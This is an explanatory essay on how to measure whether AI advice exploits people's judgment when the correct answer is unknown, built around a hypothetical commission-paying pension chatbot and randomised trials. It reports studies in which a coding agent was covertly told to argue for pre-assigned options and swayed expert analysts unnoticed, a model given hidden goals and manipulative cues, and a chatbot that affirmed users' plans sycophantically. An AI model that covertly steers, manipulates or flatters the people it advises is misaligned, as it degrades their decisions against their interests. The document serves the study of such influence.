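# Measuring whether AI advice exploits human judgment when the right answer is unknown or comes late

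## What exploitation of judgment means, and why the right answer is often missing

People now ask AI systems for advice on medical treatment, savings and public policy. This advice can change a decision by teaching the person something relevant or by playing on a weakness in how people reason. Exploitation of judgment means changing a person's decision through a predictable weakness in their reasoning, in a direction that their own informed interests do not support. Influence is the wider term and covers any change in a decision that the advice causes.

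Researchers can test an adviser by scoring its advice against the correct decisions only if they have ground truth, meaning an independent record of which decisions were correct. No such record exists when a patient chooses a cancer treatment, a voter casts a ballot, or a 35-year-old decides how to save. To find out whether advice exploits people in these situations, researchers have to study how each decision came about and what would have changed it.

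A hypothetical pension chatbot helps savers choose between two funds. Fund A charges low fees. Fund B pays the chatbot's operator a commission.

### Persuasion, error, deception and nudging

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts), or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. So if Fund B holds assets that a saver wants and Fund A lacks, and the chatbot explains this accurately, it has persuaded her honestly despite the commission. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven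 health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Much real advice is probably mixed in this way, so it seems more useful to ask how much each kind of persuasion changed people's decisions than to classify a whole conversation as one or the other.

Plain error is a different failure. If the chatbot quotes last year's fee for Fund B, a careful saver and a careless one will both get the wrong figure, and neither has reasoned badly. Honest errors should favour Fund A about as often as Fund B. If they keep favouring B, they begin to look like deception, which means systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Most writers treat deception as a kind of manipulation, but for measurement it helps to keep it separate from exploitation of judgment, because a fact-checker can catch a false statement, while exploitation can rely entirely on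 true ones. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes.

Nudges are harder to classify. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined the word for subtle, non-coercive changes in how a choice is presented, meant to improve what people choose. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses whether a surgeon who deliberately cites the survival rate has manipulated the patient. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon must use some wording. The entry compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man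 who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door.

It also matters whose interests the nudge serves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt may be supportive if the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour. The definition of exploitation of judgment similarly classifies a nudge by the outcome it leads to. A drawback is that the definition excludes tricks played on people for their own good, which many philosophers think still wrong them.

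### Rival accounts of manipulation

Philosophers use "exploitation" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them by using their vulnerability for one's own benefit, and the exploited person may still end up better off. Exploitation of judgment requires that the vulnerability lie in the person's reasoning and that the result go against their interests, but no one has to benefit. The closest theory concerns manipulation, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

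One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Read literally, this fits little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, so its more careful defenders mean that the influence escapes conscious reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give an especially influential version in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, where they define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in their decision-making. They accept that this can cost people money but consider the damage to autonomy deeper. The account handles cognitive biases well, since people seldom notice a bias at work. It handles nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure less well, because the target can see them happening and most of us would still call them manipulation. A defender can accept that these cases are not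 manipulation and classify open pressure as either coercion or persuasion by bad reasons.

Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the faulty state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. In his 1996 account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. He holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. His 2025 Mistake Account adds akratic choice, or acting against one's own better judgment, so that the theory covers pressure as well as trickery. Whether pressure works by causing akratic choice is an open question.

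Carroll and colleagues start from AI systems, which may manipulate people without any designer meaning them to, and describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary. Each brings its own difficulty:

- Incentives. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues formalise this with a causal diagram: the incentive exists when some path runs from the system's action, through the person's behaviour or beliefs, to the quantity that training maximises. A system may still fail to act on the incentive, and it may imitate manipulative text from its training data without one.
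- Intent. A system intends an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this.
- Covertness. This is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people directly is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system, or agree with whatever the question suggests.
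- Harm. Deciding which changes in a person count as harmful requires a judgment of value, and in realistic settings people will contest it.

The same adviser can count as manipulative on one of these accounts and not on another. Suppose the pension chatbot discloses its commission on the first screen and then shows savers a very expensive third fund, so that Fund B looks cheap. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. The chatbot seems not to meet that definition, because it disclosed its commission. On the view of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, it is probably still manipulative, since savers know the motive but have not noticed how the third fund influences them. Noggle would ask whether the chatbot has drawn their attention to something irrelevant.

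Exploitation of judgment requires neither intent nor covertness. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the problem of influence that arises from interaction without any identifiable human intention, and a saver who pays too much for thirty years loses the same amount whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers still need to establish that the influence worked through a weakness in the person's reasoning and that this weakness led the person away from their interests.

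### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues separate two kinds of harm that match these two requirements fairly closely. Process harm comes from the way the influence works, which damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking whatever happens next. Outcome harm follows from what the person then believes or does. In this scheme, manipulation always does process harm and may also do outcome harm, while rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, a person may follow good advice to give a child a nutritious meal without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Advice to count calories can also suit one person but hurt someone already underweight.

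The distinction matters when the right answer is missing, because researchers can look for process harm on the day of the advice. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect process harm to make bad outcomes more likely, since people are less able to choose well when an adviser uses their biases. That is plausible, but it may not hold for every adviser. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's minds. A manipulative sentence that persuades nobody still does process harm on El-Sayed and colleagues' account, but it does not exploit judgment, because exploitation requires a changed decision.

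### The weaknesses in question

The surgeon's case is an example of framing, in which two descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices. Anchoring is the pull of a number people have just seen, even an irrelevant one, as when a 3% fee makes a 1.5% fee look modest. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, and people tend to stay with it. Carroll and colleagues attribute the large effect of defaults on organ-donor registration to inertia and the mental effort of changing.

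Deference to authority is the tendency to accept a view because an apparent expert holds it. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) predicts that people will defer too much to AI assistants that seem to have superhuman intellect. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by failing to act. A saver with this bias may stay in an expensive fund because a loss after switching would feel like her own fault.

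None of these habits is always a mistake. Deferring to someone who knows more is usually sensible, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that simple rules of thumb often beat elaborate analysis when the future is uncertain. A saver who follows the chatbot because it has been accurate so far is reasoning well enough. People go wrong when they respond to something that carries no information about the choice, such as a confident tone, or give a useful cue more weight than it deserves.

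### Three reasons for a missing answer

Sometimes the outcome arrives years after the decision. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports the long-term results of the British ProtecT trial, which compared active monitoring, surgery and radiotherapy for prostate cancer that had not spread. Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men took a blood test for the disease, and 1,643 of those diagnosed with localised cancer enrolled in the trial. After fifteen years, the disease had killed 3.1% of the men in the monitoring group, 2.2% in the surgery group and 2.9% in the radiotherapy group, with no significant difference between them (Conroy, 2023, *Long-Term Mortality Low Regardless of Treatment in Local Prostate Cancer*). The cancer had spread in about 9% of the monitored men, against about 5% in the other two groups,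 according to NEJM Journal Watch. Anyone using these fifteen-year results to score the advice a man received in 2003 would have had to wait until about 2018, and their verdict would have depended on whether they counted deaths or spread.

The right answer can also be missing because nobody sees the result of the option not taken. Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes, a framework that goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each person has two possible results, Y(1) if they take an option and Y(0) if they do not, and the effect of taking it is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two happens, so no one can observe the effect for a single person. Researchers can still estimate the average effect by comparing two groups that are alike on average, which random assignment can provide.

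Even in finance, where anyone can look up the price of a fund they turned down, the outcome of the rejected choice is partly unknown. A saver in Fund B cannot know, for example, whether she would have kept paying into Fund A or sold everything in a slump. Thirty years of returns also do not show which fund was the better choice at the start, because a sound decision can meet with bad luck.

The last gap would remain even if researchers could see every outcome. Suppose a town votes on a new road, and everyone knows for certain that it will cut ten minutes from the journey to work and destroy a wood. How each resident should vote still depends on how much she cares about the time and about the wood, so if a chatbot moves her from no to yes, we can't judge whether its advice was right until we know what she values. Patients are often in the same position. Hamdy and colleagues conclude that choosing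 a therapy for localised prostate cancer means weighing benefits against harms, and two men with identical scans may reasonably weigh them differently.

### What two percentages can and cannot say about the pension adviser

Suppose 40% of savers choose Fund B without advice and 58% choose it with the pension adviser's advice. If the two groups of savers are alike, the adviser's estimated influence is the difference, an increase of 18 percentage points. In the notation above, with Y now standing for the choice itself (1 for Fund B, 0 for Fund A), the average of Y(1) is 0.58, the average of Y(0) is 0.40, and the difference is 0.18.

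It does not even settle how many people the adviser influenced. Some savers may have moved from A to B and others from B to A, and the 18 points are only the first share minus the second. The movement into Fund B could be as small as 18% of all savers or as large as 58%:

| What savers would choose | Least movement | Most movement |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A with or without advice | 42% | 2% |
| Fund B with or without advice | 40% | 0% |
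| A without advice, B with it | 18% | 58% |
| B without advice, A with it | 0% | 40% |

Both columns match the 40% and the 58% exactly. For the same reason, two equal figures would not rule out exploitation. The adviser might trick 20 savers in every hundred into choosing Fund B while giving another 20 good reasons to leave it.

The figures also fit very different explanations for why people moved. Perhaps Fund B guarantees savers against losses, the chatbot explains accurately that the guarantee costs more, and cautious people close to retirement decide to pay for it. Perhaps the two funds hold nearly the same shares, and the chatbot shows a more expensive fund first and preselects B. Or somebody may have forgotten to update the table of fees. The commission gives the operator a motive, which is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish which explanation is true.

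The correct share is not 40% either. Unadvised savers have biases of their own, and some may pick Fund B because they recognise the bank's name. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem in judging systems that recommend content. If any change from a person's starting point counts as harm, a news service harms its readers by informing them. It is also unclear whether having no recommender should mean seeing random posts, using a competitor's system, or having no platform at all.

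To say whether the pension adviser exploited anyone, researchers would need several further facts, none of which is the value of either fund in thirty years' time:

- How savers came to be in each group. If people who already leaned toward Fund B were more likely to open the chatbot, part of the 18 points is not influence.
- What the unadvised savers had instead, which might be nothing, a leaflet, or a salesman on the same commission.
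- What the chatbot told people about fees, risks and the commission, and whether it was true.
- Whether the shift persists across information-matched variants, which are versions of the advice that convey the same facts and differ only in wording, order, tone or apparent source.
- How many savers moved in each direction and who they were, since an average can hide a small group that bears most of the cost.
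- What the savers who moved wanted from a pension, including how much risk and expense they would accept for it.
- What they understood when they chose, and whether they would choose Fund B again once someone had explained the fee and the commission to them.

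## Randomised experiments on whether AI advice changes decisions

A study with a counterfactual design estimates what people would have decided without the advice, or with different advice. The most reliable kind is a randomised experiment, in which researchers assign advice at random so that savers who already like Fund B are about equally common in every group.

These experiments need human participants. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran one of the largest at Google DeepMind, point out that fixed benchmarks can show how a model behaves under various conditions, but manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view. Simulated users are useful only to the extent that they resemble real users.

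### Setting up the comparison

Researchers first choose the arms, which are the groups they will compare. Suppose researchers testing the pension adviser randomly assign 600 savers to three arms of 200 each. Savers in the first arm choose a fund without advice. Those in the second use the unmodified chatbot, which argues for Fund B. Those in the third use the same chatbot, instructed to argue for Fund A.

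Before receiving any advice, every saver states which fund she would choose. This makes the estimate of the advice's effect more precise, because much of the variation in savers' final choices comes from differences in their initial choices. It also lets the researchers see who switched. But someone who has just stated a preference may defend it more stubbornly than she would outside the experiment. Researchers can check for this by asking only a random half of the savers for an initial choice.

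The savers then get their advice, or none, and make a final choice. Suppose the results are these:

| Arm | Savers who choose Fund B |
|---|---|
| No advice | 40% |
| Chatbot argues for Fund B | 58% |
| Chatbot argues for Fund A | 30% |

Switching the chatbot from arguing for A to arguing for B raised B's share by an estimated 28 percentage points, the difference between the last two shares (0.58 − 0.30 = 0.28). Compared with the unadvised arm, arguing for B raised B's share by 18 points, and arguing for A lowered it by 10.

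Chance would produce some difference between the arms, so researchers also need the standard error of the difference. For two shares p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). Here it is 4.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 19 to 37 points. With 50 savers per arm, the interval would run from about 9 to 47 points. If each saver made several decisions, researchers would also have to account for the similarity between one person's decisions, since 200 decisions by 50 people carry less information than 200 decisions by 200 people.

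### Why the direction can come from a coin

None of this arithmetic uses the correct choice of fund, which is especially clear when a coin flip picks the adviser's side for each person. Suppose people choosing between A and B match the adviser 86% of the time, whichever side it takes. They choose A 86% of the time when the adviser argues for A and 14% of the time when it argues for B, so the effect is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points.

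If a fair coin decides which option the adviser argues for, the effect can also be calculated as 2m − 1, where m is the overall rate of agreement with the adviser. This holds even if one option is more popular. For example, if people agree 96% of the time when the adviser argues for A and 76% when it argues for B, m is 0.86 and the effect is 0.72. This matches the difference between how often people choose A when the adviser argues for A (96%) and when it argues for B (24%).

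Suppose a coin flip determines the advice, the advice has no influence, and 70% of people choose A regardless. Choices will match the advice 70% of the time when it is A and 30% of the time when it is B, which averages to 50%. So 50% is the benchmark for no influence, whichever option people prefer and whichever is better.

Like the pension adviser's 18 points, the 72 points are a net figure. If nobody habitually does the opposite of what the adviser recommends, 72% of people would choose whichever option it recommended and 28% would choose the same option regardless. Half of those fixed choices match the coin by chance, which accounts for the other 14 points of agreement.

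### Expert analysts and a hidden lean

The 86% figure comes from a trial that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published on 27 October 2026. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Fifty of them analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption behind the trial, that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

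The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the farms of a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to extend or end it. The cooperative wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%. The estimate required four choices, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists some of the pairs. Analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare productivity levels after statistical adjustment, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. They also had to decide whether to cover the whole membership or only the farms enrolled in the programme, and how to weight the data.

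For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent received a hidden instruction to argue for it. The agent had to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), nobody guessed that the agent's position had been set beforehand. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

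The analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the rate for each choice. The right-hand column applies the 2m − 1 formula, on the assumption that the coin split the analysts evenly:

| Choice | Agreement with the agent | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting of the data | 90% | 80 points |
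| Method of comparison | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | 81% | 62 points |

Many of the analysts may have had no opinion for the agent to overcome. The agent gave its view first in more than three-quarters of the decisions, and in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A more demanding test is whether the agent could change the minds of analysts who had already taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. The 6% serves as a baseline, since people sometimes change their minds unprompted. Herdagdelen and colleagues report a difference of 53 points after rounding. That estimate is probably much less precise than the main one, since analysts can have already taken a side in at most about 46 of the 200 decisions.

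The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured doing so, against 36% when it favoured the alternative. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate an effect of 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the agent's lean had no effect. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that the test was one-sided, counting only results in the expected direction, and that the p-value was 0.037 before adjusting for participants' characteristics. A two-sided test would roughly double both p-values. With 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

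By that stage the analysts had a number to compare with the cooperative's threshold, which left less room for argument, but the number depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based only on the coin flips for those choices were right for 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An adviser could therefore have a large effect on a conclusion without arguing for it directly. It would be sensible to randomise the pension adviser's smaller steps too, such as which fees the chatbot includes in a comparison or how many years of returns it shows.

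Researchers who relied on interviews with the analysts instead of randomisation would have missed most of the agent's influence. When the analysts justified their choices after the task, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these people about as much as those who said it had played the leading role. This doesn't prove self-deception, because someone can sincerely call a view her own after hearing a good argument for it.

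凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), on a Chinese news portal, reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. But a trial of 50 people is too small to show much about differences between subgroups. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. An agronomist might have been less swayed by advice on whether to measure yield by the hectare.

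### What the comparison group receives

The coin-flip estimate compares the effects of advice in one direction with advice in the other, so it doesn't show what the analysts would have chosen without AI. Another 11 analysts worked without AI, but they chose to. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it. The 11 were also less experienced on average, as Mediafax notes, so it's impossible to tell how much of these differences the agent caused.

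Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people recruited through crowd-working platforms in the UK, the US and India. Each participant first rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants, chosen at random, then talked with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, for at least five exchanges, while the control group read static information cards. Everyone then gave a final view and was asked to act on it in two ways, by committing in principle and by committing money.

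The cards were also one-sided, which makes them a sensible control for measuring what conversation with a model adds to slanted reading, but a poor one for measuring the model's whole influence. Suppose the cards would move a person's belief from 50 to 60, and the chat would move it from 50 to 63. The estimated effect would be 3 points, even though the chat moves her belief by 13. If the cards were more persuasive than the chat, the estimate would be negative, although both push her belief in the same direction.

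Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between domains, and in health they reportedly went in the opposite direction. Because the control group saw cards, a negative result would show only that the model did worse than the cards, and its health advice might still have influenced people. Results also differed significantly between countries, so a company that had tested its pension adviser on British savers would have to test it again in India.

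The people who talked to the model were in one of two arms. Under explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative cues, which are recognisable techniques for bypassing a person's reasoning. Under non-explicit steering, it had the hidden goal but no list of techniques, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The cues reportedly appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. If so, the goal alone led to some manipulative behaviour, and the instructions to use the cues led to much more.

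The frequency of cues matched poorly with how far people moved. This could be because the cues don't work, or because the model used more of them on people who were resisting. In the second case, cues would go along with small changes in belief even if each one had some effect. The experiment randomised the instructions, but the number of cues in a conversation depended partly on how the participant responded. To find out what a cue does, researchers would have to randomise the cues themselves.

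*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice with human advice and with no advice. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. They were randomly assigned to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 first, discuss it with another participant first, or get no advice. About 420 of the 572 people in the final sample made this decision, and the rest were the human advisers.

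Average donations were £25.80 after advice from the model, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors and found the data 2.37 times as likely if the model's advice had no effect as under a hypothesis that allowed for one, which is weak evidence for no effect. Calculated from the test statistic, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the model's advice and no advice runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the model reduced giving by about a third.

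Both comparisons were imperfect. People in the advice arms stated a preliminary amount before they chatted, while people without advice went straight to the final decision, so the arms differed in more than advice. Only 64% of those who talked to a human believed they had, though the results changed little when Maier and colleagues excluded those who did not.

### Effects that cancel out

The model's recommendations help explain the null result on donations. Maier and colleagues did not assign it a side to argue. When they asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested a sum in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

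The model seems to have adapted to the person it was talking to. Maier and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and found that the model affirmed the advisee's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. If the model reassures both a person who intends to keep everything and a person who intends to give everything away, each may become more certain, and someone who was wavering may make up their mind, but the average donation will hardly change. Comparing averages is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of influence.

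People also rated the model as more rational and trustworthy than human advisers, by nearly one standard deviation on each measure, which is far more than its effect on donations would suggest. Researchers who relied on a satisfaction survey could therefore overestimate the model's influence, whereas the accounts of the analysts who left out the agent could lead them to underestimate it.

Effects can also cancel out between different kinds of people. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either an adviser that always made a recommendation or one that abstained on some decisions. They also chose those decisions at random, so the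 abstaining adviser's recommendations were no better on average than the other's.

People who considered themselves expert accepted more of the advice when the adviser was selective. People with low opinions of their own expertise tended to accept less. To estimate this, researchers commonly fit an equation such as

Y = a + bZ + cE + dZE

where Y is acceptance of advice, Z is 1 for the selective adviser and 0 for the constant one, and E is perceived expertise. The effect of selective advice on a given person is then b + dE. If d is positive and b is negative, the effect can be positive for one person and negative for another. A trial with equal numbers of each could report an average of zero even though the design had changed almost everyone's behaviour.

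Wolczynski and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. Confident people have to keep weighing the adviser's opinion against their own, and they do less of this when the adviser speaks up less often. These people also became less likely to accept the constant adviser's advice over repeated decisions, although it was always appropriate. The explanation is plausible but less secure than the main result, because the study did not randomise participants' confidence or how tired they felt. Unlike the analysts' trial, the study used scenarios with a scored best option, so it could also measure accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, selective advice made self-described experts more accurate.

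Researchers testing the pension adviser should decide in advance which groups of savers to examine and recruit enough of each. If they search through dozens of subgroups afterwards, some will show an effect by chance. How often the chatbot speaks is also worth randomising, because an operator could raise acceptance of a biased recommendation by having the chatbot stay silent about everything else.

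### Small stakes and scripted advisers

Researchers can't ethically test whether people can be persuaded to give up their pensions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They used low-level harms as a stand-in for serious ones, and showed participants a debriefing video followed by a compulsory quiz. In the donation study, each person had a chance of winning a real prize. If there was one prize for about 420 decision-makers, the average stake was about 23 pence per person.

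Small stakes could bias the result in either direction. People may think harder about a pension than about a lottery ticket, in which case experiments exaggerate an adviser's influence. They may also find a pension more confusing or frightening and rely on the adviser more. In a separate set of five experiments with 3,132 people, described by TecnoAndroid, deliberately wrong AI suggestions made participants less willing to say "I don't know". Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. That counts against the idea that people would stop deferring if they had more to lose, although the payments in such experiments are presumably small compared with a pension.

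The short duration of these experiments may be a bigger problem. We can learn little from an hour with a coding agent or five exchanges with a chatbot about how a saver uses advice from an AI she has consulted for ten years. She has had time to discover its faults, but also to get out of the habit of checking its advice.

The researchers in these experiments set how their advisers behaved. Herdagdelen and colleagues deliberately strengthened the agent's leans to measure the effect, and Akbulut and colleagues gave their model hidden goals. These trials therefore estimate what happens if an adviser pushes in one direction, but not how often deployed advisers do so. A complete assessment needs both, because a chatbot that moves savers by only 3 points but favours Fund B in every conversation with a million people may do more damage than one that could move them by 28 points but almost never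 takes a side.

Ordinary models favour some options without being told to. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. In the trial, the agent pushed analysts in different directions depending on a coin flip, so their errors of judgment partly cancelled out. In ordinary use, the same agent would push many teams in the same direction, and they might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

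Researchers cannot reliably learn which way a model's advice leans by asking it a question in isolation. Anyone who had asked ChatGPT-5.5 the donation question that way would have wrongly predicted that it would urge people to give away everything. For the pension adviser, researchers would need to record what it recommends in realistic conversations with different kinds of savers, then run a randomised trial to estimate how much those recommendations change savers' decisions.

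### Influence by good reasons and bad

These designs measure influence, whether or not it exploits anyone. The agent in the analysts' trial did not lie or use pressure. Its main fault, if it had one, was "making the case for only one option", a phrase KIberblick quotes from the paper. TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up intellectual autonomy. That seems at least partly right, since an analyst who sees little difference between two methods loses nothing obvious by taking the one her agent recommends.

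The coin flip limits this defence. People who would have followed the agent to either option didn't decide by their own view of what the cooperative needed. If the two options were equally good for the purpose, the agent did them no harm. If one suited the cooperative better, about half of these people ended up with the worse one, and the agent's honesty didn't prevent it. The experiment doesn't measure which option was better, so it works without ground truth but can't distinguish between these situations.

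Google DeepMind's measure of success has the same problem. Akbulut and colleagues call it persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy, because a changed belief may result from honest persuasion as well as from manipulative cues. They cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the amount of factual detail in a model's replies was one of the main influences on how persuasive they were. If that holds for pensions, a chatbot could have a very large effect by teaching savers things they were glad to know.

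Comparing advice for Fund A with advice for Fund B doesn't remove the difficulty, because a chatbot arguing for Fund A will mention low fees and one arguing for Fund B will mention something else. The 28 points therefore reflect both the facts savers learned and how the chatbot presented them. Researchers can separate the two effects only by giving both arms the same facts.

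## Experiments that keep the facts the same and change the presentation

Researchers can separate the effect of the pension adviser's facts from the effect of how it presents them by adding a group of savers to the randomised experiment who get the same facts in plain wording. The plain version and the adviser's own text are information-matched variants, so if the two groups choose differently, the difference should come from the presentation.

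### From a list of facts to a comparison

Researchers first list every claim in the adviser's conversations that bears on the choice, such as Fund B's fee, its guarantee against losses and its past returns. They should also note what each claim leaves out. In a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. One saves 200 people for certain and the other is a gamble. The usual wording gives both outcomes of the gamble but omits the 400 people whom the certain option fails to save. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that adding this omitted information radically changes the framing effect. So if the adviser mentions only the eight years in ten when Fund B beat the market, a plain statement that also mentions the other two years is not a close match, even though readers could infer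 them from the original claim.

When researchers write the variants, it is safer to have several people each write a plain version, because no wording is perfectly neutral. The variants should also have the same format. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that talking with a model moved people's political opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. If savers chatted with the adviser but read the plain version as a leaflet, researchers could not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of conversation. If both groups use a chatbot, its replies will vary, so researchers must either script both versions or search the transcripts afterwards for facts that only one group received.

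Independent readers then check whether the two versions give the same facts. Each reads one version, without knowing the purpose of the study, and uses it to answer questions such as what Fund B charges and whether savers can leave early. They can also answer "The text doesn't say." If readers of one version can answer a question that readers of the other can't, the researchers rewrite the texts and test them on new readers.

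In the experiment, savers choose a fund and report what they believe about it. Two texts can state the same fee, but fewer people will remember it from a text that buries it in a long paragraph. If savers who read that text underestimate the fee, the wording probably worked partly by hiding it. If the two groups hold the same beliefs but choose differently, tone or a preselected option is a likelier cause. Answering questions about beliefs may change a later choice, and people who have already chosen may adjust their answers to fit, so researchers can ask half of the savers before the choice and half after it.

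### Six points from information, twelve from presentation

Suppose the comparison gives these results:

| Arm | Savers who choose Fund B | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 40% | |
| Neutral statement of the adviser's facts | 46% | +6 points |
| Adviser's own wording | 58% | +12 points |

The adviser's total influence is still 18 points. Six come from the information and twelve from the presentation, because 58 − 40 = (46 − 40) + (58 − 46). Separating an effect into parts takes many more people than detecting it. With 200 savers in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the twelve points would run from about 2 to 22, and the interval for the six points would include zero. With 1,000 savers in each arm, the intervals would be about 8 to 16 and 2 to 10.

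The sum is true whatever the texts contain, but the labels "information" and "presentation" are accurate only if the two texts convey the same facts and the plain version is reasonably neutral. If the adviser's version also mentions a guarantee, some of the twelve points come from the added information. If the plain version is so dull that savers skip it, the adviser's wording will look more powerful than it is. If several plain versions produced shares between 43% and 50%, the presentation effect could be from 8 to 15 points, and researchers should report that range.

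The twelve points measure the effect of the warm tone on savers who also get the facts. Without the facts, the same tone might have a smaller effect. Suppose another group hears only the tone, and 47% choose Fund B. Then the facts alone add six points, the tone alone adds seven, and the remaining five of the 18-point total appear only when savers get both. The data give no basis for attributing those five points to either the facts or the tone.

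The last condition, and the hardest to meet, is that savers learn nothing from the choice of wording itself. The main objection to the method is about this condition.

### How closely real studies match the facts

None of the main experiments on AI advice has perfectly matched arms, but those in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) are close in content. Participants in Japan predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed-daters would want to meet again. They made a first prediction, read advice from a panel of AI models, and then made a final prediction. Each model was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a short explanation of each model's prediction based on the three features that had influenced it most. In the human-like version, each adviser also had a face, a name and a conversational style.

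When people disagreed with the majority of a three-model panel, they switched to its answer about equally often in both versions:

| Task | Standard panel | Human-like panel |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% |
| Dating | 45% | 52% |

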